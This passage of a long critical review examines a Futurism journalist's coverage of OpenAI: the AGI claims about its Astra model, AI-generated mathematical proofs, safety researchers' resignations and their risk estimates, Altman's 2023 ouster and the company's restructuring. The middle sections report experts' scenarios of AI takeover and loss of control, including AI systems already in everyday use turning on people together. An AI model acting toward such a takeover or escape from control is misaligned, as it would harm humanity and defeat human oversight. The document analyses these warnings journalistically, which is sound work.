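Information Age collected several critics' replies. Toby Walsh, who had complained about Sutskever's tweet in 2022, said he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial tasks that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, objected that OpenAI had no definition of AGI stable enough to test. Brockman had pointed to Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that compares AI with people, but the foundation behind the benchmark said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI.

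Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, posted that "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* criticized Huang for not defining AGI and Marcus for setting requirements that looked more like superintelligence. This is a fair complaint about some skeptics, who can keep raising the bar for AGI just as OpenAI's executives can lower it.

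Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that declaring it would have no significance. Walsh, an AI researcher, agreed that the term was irrelevant marketing, but told Information Age that it was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. Al-Sibai had made the same argument twenty months earlier.

If Brockman was making a pitch, it doesn't seem to have worked very well. Three months later OpenAI was having trouble raising $20 billion. Its rival Anthropic raised $81 billion in November by selling shares to the public, according to Landymore. Revenue is a likelier explanation for the difference than talk of AGI, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also predicted that AGI could come as early as 2026. Anthropic took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter and had an operating loss of only $567 million,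 though Dina cautions that the two companies count some sales differently.

Al-Sibai may have overestimated how much investors care about AGI. A promise of AGI probably mattered more to investors in January 2025, when OpenAI had less revenue, than in late 2026, when they could compare two companies' sales.

Her account was also incomplete, because OpenAI did spend heavily on the computing power it said it needed. According to Axios, it trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialized chips in Texas, in its largest training run so far. Even if Astra was not AGI, as some critics said, it was much more capable than the system Al-Sibai was writing about.

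### Proofs and AI research

In January 2025 Al-Sibai thought OpenAI's gains might be "already leveling off", but they weren't. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced AI-generated results in mathematics, computer science and physics, which Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

One of them is a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. It settles half of a famous prize problem, but not the other half, about the "mass gap". A committee of five physicists and mathematicians reviewed the work and explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that the theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish what the company had announced. The committee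 wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on.

OpenAI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. As Cook explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026), the hypothesis concerns how long it takes to determine whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. With *n* variables, there are $2^n$ combinations to check. The hypothesis held that, for some fixed positive number *c*, every method for solving a standard version of the problem called 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ time in the worst case. The new algorithm takes $2^{o(n)}$ time, which means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

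The result won't help anyone solve problems faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm still checks every combination unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number more than 39,000 digits long. No computer could store such a formula. The result matters for theory, because researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Anthropic (2026) published a refutation by its own model a day after OpenAI, in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

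These results are extraordinary, and Al-Sibai's articles give readers little reason to expect them. They still fall well short of AGI by OpenAI's definition, because proving theorems is a tiny part of the world's paid work. Theorem proving also suits AI unusually well, since a computer can check every step of a formal proof and give the model immediate feedback on its errors.

No computer can check a choice of research question in the same way. According to Kahn, OpenAI's staff still set its research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue, and high-level planning is a minimal share of the work they give to agents. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher that would choose its own questions and need less supervision.

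## How she covers safety resignations, Altman's ouster and the restructuring

Al-Sibai is less skeptical of people who leave OpenAI over safety than she is of Altman. She suspects a pitch to investors when Altman announces that AGI is near, but when a departing researcher warns that nobody is ready for AGI, she passes the warning on, usually with a joke, without questioning the motive. There is a decent case for treating the two differently, but it has weakened since she wrote, because in 2026 people who still lead research at AI companies voiced the same fears.

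### Warnings from former staff

In spring 2023, Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* reported on Paul Christiano's interview with the *Bankless* podcast. Fortune (2023) identified Christiano as OpenAI's former head of language model alignment, the work of getting models to do what people intend. He put the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead at "something like a 10-20 percent", though the headline gives only the top of that range.

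Christiano also mentioned a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Al-Sibai quoted both estimates without explaining how they fit together. The higher one applies only once human-level AI exists, and "doom" may cover disasters other than a takeover. She introduced it by writing that all bets are off once AI passes "the human sentience threshold", but Christiano was talking about AI's abilities, not sentience. She had also conflated the two in her reporting on Sutskever a year earlier.

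She was more careful with his account of how a takeover might happen. Christiano expected a transition that would take perhaps a year and accelerate throughout. He thought the most likely way for AI to kill people was for systems already in everyday use to turn on them together, not for one system to come "out of the blue".

Christiano had left OpenAI in 2021 to do theoretical research, and his estimate was about AI in general, although the label "Ex-OpenAI" makes him sound like an insider exposing the company. The article's criticism of OpenAI comes from Al-Sibai, who wrote that the company "pays lip service to alignment".

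Her October 2024 article on Miles Brundage, *OpenAI’s AGI Czar Quits, Saying the Company Isn’t ready*, is more about OpenAI's conduct. Brundage, who led the company's work on preparing for AGI, resigned after six years and wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready". OpenAI moved his team's members to other groups. Al-Sibai pointed out that it had dissolved another safety team less than six months earlier, and that pattern is a better reason for concern than anyone's probability estimate. She also included Brundage's complaint that the term AGI suggests a single threshold when there are many levels.

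But Al-Sibai made Brundage's warning sound more like an accusation than it was. He had added that OpenAI's leaders probably wouldn't dispute it, and that being unready now is different from being off track to be ready in time. She wrote only that he had shared his outlook with them.

Two similar Futurism articles may be Al-Sibai's. One covers Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI in late 2024, after Brundage left. Campbell said she was "unsettled by some of the shifts" at the company, and Futurism called her parting message "a salient warning". Al-Sibai's piece on Kazemi links to an article about a safety researcher's resignation, apparently this one, but the link doesn't show that she wrote it.

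The other, from June 2024, covers Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher. He put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at around 70%, according to the summary in Best of AI's *OpenAI Insider Estimates 70 Percent Chance* (2024). The estimate was Kokotajlo's own, although the OECD's *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* (2024) attributes it to a group of current and former staff.

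### Are people who leave more believable?

The best defense of Al-Sibai's approach is that people who leave OpenAI have less to gain financially from their claims. Altman's optimism helps the company raise money. When Kokotajlo resigned, however, he risked losing millions of dollars of equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to disparage OpenAI, according to 80,000 Hours.

Their complaints are also partly about how OpenAI behaves. Jan Leike, who resigned as a leader of its safety research in May 2024, wrote in a series of posts that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). His criticism could be true even if AGI is fifty years away. By August 2024, Kokotajlo was saying that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety researchers had left. Fortune (2024) named several of them, including John Schulman, a co-founder of the company.

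Still, some people who leave have commercial interests of their own. Schulman joined Anthropic, a competitor, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion. Others leave for better pay. Futurism's mid-2025 article on OpenAI's week-long shutdown reported that Meta had hired at least eight OpenAI researchers in a week, and that Altman said some of Meta's offers included $100 million signing bonuses. So we can't learn much about safety from the number of departures unless we know why people left.

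Al-Sibai has a harder problem, because most of the people who gave these warnings assume powerful AI is coming soon. Leike ended his posts by telling his former colleagues to "learn to feel the AGI". Campbell wrote about "vastly more powerful systems we think could arrive this decade", and Kokotajlo expected AGI by 2027. If disagreement among experts is a reason to doubt Altman's confidence about AGI, it is also a reason to doubt Kokotajlo's forecast. Kokotajlo's honesty suggests he believed the forecast, but it is only weak evidence that he was right.

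Al-Sibai could have avoided the problem by endorsing only the complaints about conduct. She sometimes came close, as in the Brundage article, where she called AGI "still-theoretical" and described the AI he expected as "purportedly human-level". But she never explained how much of his warning would still apply if AGI turned out to be far off.

Her May 2025 article *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"* retells a story about Sutskever from the journalist Karen Hao, who was about to publish a book on OpenAI. At a meeting in summer 2023, Sutskever began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker", and a researcher interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. Sutskever replied that they would definitely build one before releasing AGI, and that getting into it would be optional. Two other people who were there confirmed that he had mentioned a bunker.

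Sutskever's remark is some of the best evidence in Al-Sibai's coverage that talk of AGI at OpenAI was sincere. He was speaking to colleagues, not investors, and few investors would find it reassuring. She took it to show how confident OpenAI's leadership "was, and remains" in its technology. It shows that Sutskever was confident in 2023, but he had left a year before she wrote, so it isn't evidence of what the company's leaders still believed.

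She also called him a "mad scientist" and an "AGI soothsayer". She evidently doesn't defer to everyone who leaves OpenAI and fears AGI, and the grander the claim, the more she mocks it. The bunker story appealed to other journalists too, though. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) reported it in *Fortune*, in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*.

### The same fears from inside

By 2026 the field no longer divided into optimistic executives and frightened former staff, though people kept resigning with warnings. In February, CNN (2026) reported that the departing head of a safety team at Anthropic had said "the world is in peril". In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused them of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030.

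Anthropic's current head of alignment replied to Coxon and called him "correct", according to Fortune (2026). That same week, OpenAI's head of research, Jakob Pachocki, published his own concerns for humanity.

Christiano has become more worried since Al-Sibai wrote about him. In September he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). "Most people could die," he wrote. Semafor said he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and to be made safe.

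The estimates differ in what they cover as well as in size:

| Who | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 10–20% chance of a takeover that leaves many or most people dead |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2024 | About 70% chance that AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity |
| Anthropic's head of alignment | September 2026 | More than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within ten years |
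| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | 10% chance of human extinction is "not unreasonable" |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | "Meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon |

These are personal judgments, and averaging them would be a mistake. But people with quite different interests express fear of AI, so most of them probably mean it. That makes it hard to believe that the fear is only a grievance of former employees, or only a way for companies to make their products sound powerful.

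### The November 2023 ouster

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. The board had the power to do this because the nonprofit controlled the business and Altman, unusually for a founder, owned no shares. He had presented this power as a safeguard, telling Bloomberg that summer, "The board can fire me. I think that's important", as Fortune (2023) reported.

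The safeguard failed when Altman returned less than a week after his firing. Most of the staff had threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Sutskever, who had voted to fire him, announced that he "deeply" regretted taking part, according to Fortune (2023). Of the four directors who had voted against Altman, Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats, and Adam D'Angelo kept his.

Christian broke the news for Futurism in *OpenAI Just Fired Sam Altman, Its Charismatic CEO*. Al-Sibai followed a few days later with *OpenAI’s Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*, which drew on a *New York Times* report about a dispute between Altman and Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Toner had co-written a paper that seemed to criticize OpenAI's approach to safety and praise Anthropic's. In an email to colleagues, Altman wrote that criticism from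 a board member "carries a lot of weight", and he raised the question of removing her.

The dispute was about whether someone whose job was to oversee OpenAI could criticize it in public, but the line below Al-Sibai's headline, "The girls were fighting", makes the firing sound like a personal quarrel. Al-Sibai reported a detail that shows how seriously Toner took that job, but she exaggerated it. She wrote that Toner thought destroying the company would fit its mission better than bringing Altman back. In the *Times* report, Toner had argued only that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission.

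In December Toner still wouldn't explain the firing. Al-Sibai was right to complain, in *Ex-OpenAI Board Member Refuses to Say Why She Fired Sam Altman*, that nobody knew what Altman had supposedly been dishonest about. Toner gave some answers the following May. She said the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, a remark that Hetzner (2024) put in the headline of *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She also said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

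Hao's later reporting is consistent with this account. According to Slashdot's summary, *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, the board had found that Altman was not forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the company's procedures for reviewing new products. Sutskever told three directors that he didn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI".

So the board's complaint about honesty was partly a complaint about safety, because directors can't oversee risks that the chief executive hides from them. Al-Sibai covered the two complaints separately. In 2023 she wrote about "vague allegations of dishonesty", and in the bunker article she attributed the ouster to worries about how OpenAI was handling its technology, without mentioning honesty. She also guessed there that Sutskever had changed sides "to save his skin". He may have, but most of the staff were threatening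 to leave, so he could just as well have feared for the company.

Al-Sibai also mentioned the ouster in *Lazy Sam Altman Hires New OpenAI “CEO” to Do All the Work*, though it played a much smaller part there. The article covered Altman's hiring of Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart, as OpenAI's "CEO of Applications" in May 2025. Al-Sibai suggested that the events of 2023 "could potentially be informing" the change, but she gave no evidence for this and ended by conceding that Altman seemed to be "calling the shots".

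Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's heads of operations, finance and products would report to Simo instead of Altman. Al-Sibai quoted Ed Zitron, a technology writer and critic of the AI industry, who asked what a chief executive does if not oversee sales, marketing and finance. Altman said he would focus on "research, compute, and safety". Simo would run what OpenAI called its "traditional" company functions and report to Altman.

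"Lazy" is a joke, but the article gives no reason to think Altman would be working less. Research and computing power are central to OpenAI's plans and very expensive. Al-Sibai could have asked a more useful question about safety, since Altman was promising to spend more time on it a year after OpenAI dissolved one safety team and seven months after it dissolved another.

### Was OpenAI "forced" to stay a nonprofit?

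In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, or PBC, which would run the business. The nonprofit would hold shares but lose control. On 5 May 2025 the company revised the plan so that the arm would still become a PBC but the nonprofit would keep control of it.

The headline of Al-Sibai's article on this decision, *OpenAI Forced to Abandon Plans to Become For-Profit*, is misleading, because a PBC is a for-profit company and OpenAI had run a for-profit arm since 2019. OpenAI abandoned its plan to remove the nonprofit's control, but kept a change that investors wanted, replacing the old limits on their returns with ordinary shares. Al-Sibai explained the PBC accurately in the article, but still concluded that the plan was "a pretty far cry" from a genuine for-profit venture, even though OpenAI was moving closer to one, at least in its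 finances.

"Forced" is easier to defend, although she probably credited the wrong people. She wrote that the reversal was due "in part" to Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI for straying from its founding mission. Her evidence was that OpenAI's announcement mentioned "the mission", which she took as an allusion to his lawsuit, but OpenAI had been writing about its mission for years before Musk sued.

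OpenAI said it had listened to civic leaders and held "constructive dialogue" with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. That suited the company better than saying it had given in to pressure, but it is also plausible. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities and can go to court to protect their assets. Musk had less leverage. In March 2025 a federal judge refused his request to block the conversion while his case continued, though she offered him an early trial.

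Neither side in the lawsuit agreed with Al-Sibai's headline. An OpenAI insider called the suit "baseless", and Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the announcement "changes nothing", which would mean Musk hadn't forced OpenAI to abandon anything. Al-Sibai quoted both but insisted that the lawsuit had "played a role". It may have, by drawing attention to the plan and threatening OpenAI with a trial, but the attorneys general probably mattered more. She didn't mention them when she brought up the reversal again in the Simo article.

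OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and the power to appoint its directors. Landymore covered the deal in Futurism's *OpenAI Successfully Sheds Its Roots as an Ethical Non-Profit*. Within six months, Futurism had reported both that OpenAI couldn't become a for-profit company and that it had become one, although the basic plan had hardly changed in between.

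The effectiveness of the nonprofit's control depends on who sits on its board. Al-Sibai described the board of May 2025 as "the same one that fired Altman". It was legally the same board, but most of the directors who fired him had left, as she had reported herself. The 2023 board used its strongest power when it fired Altman, but it couldn't keep him out. That failure is a better reason to doubt the nonprofit's control than anything in her article on the restructuring.

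In May 2026, a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). A lawsuit can put pressure on a company even if it fails, so the verdict doesn't prove Al-Sibai wrong about the suit's influence a year earlier. She had also called the suit "almost certainly jealousy-based", but a motive doesn't show whether someone is right, whether it's Musk's for suing or Altman's for promising AGI.
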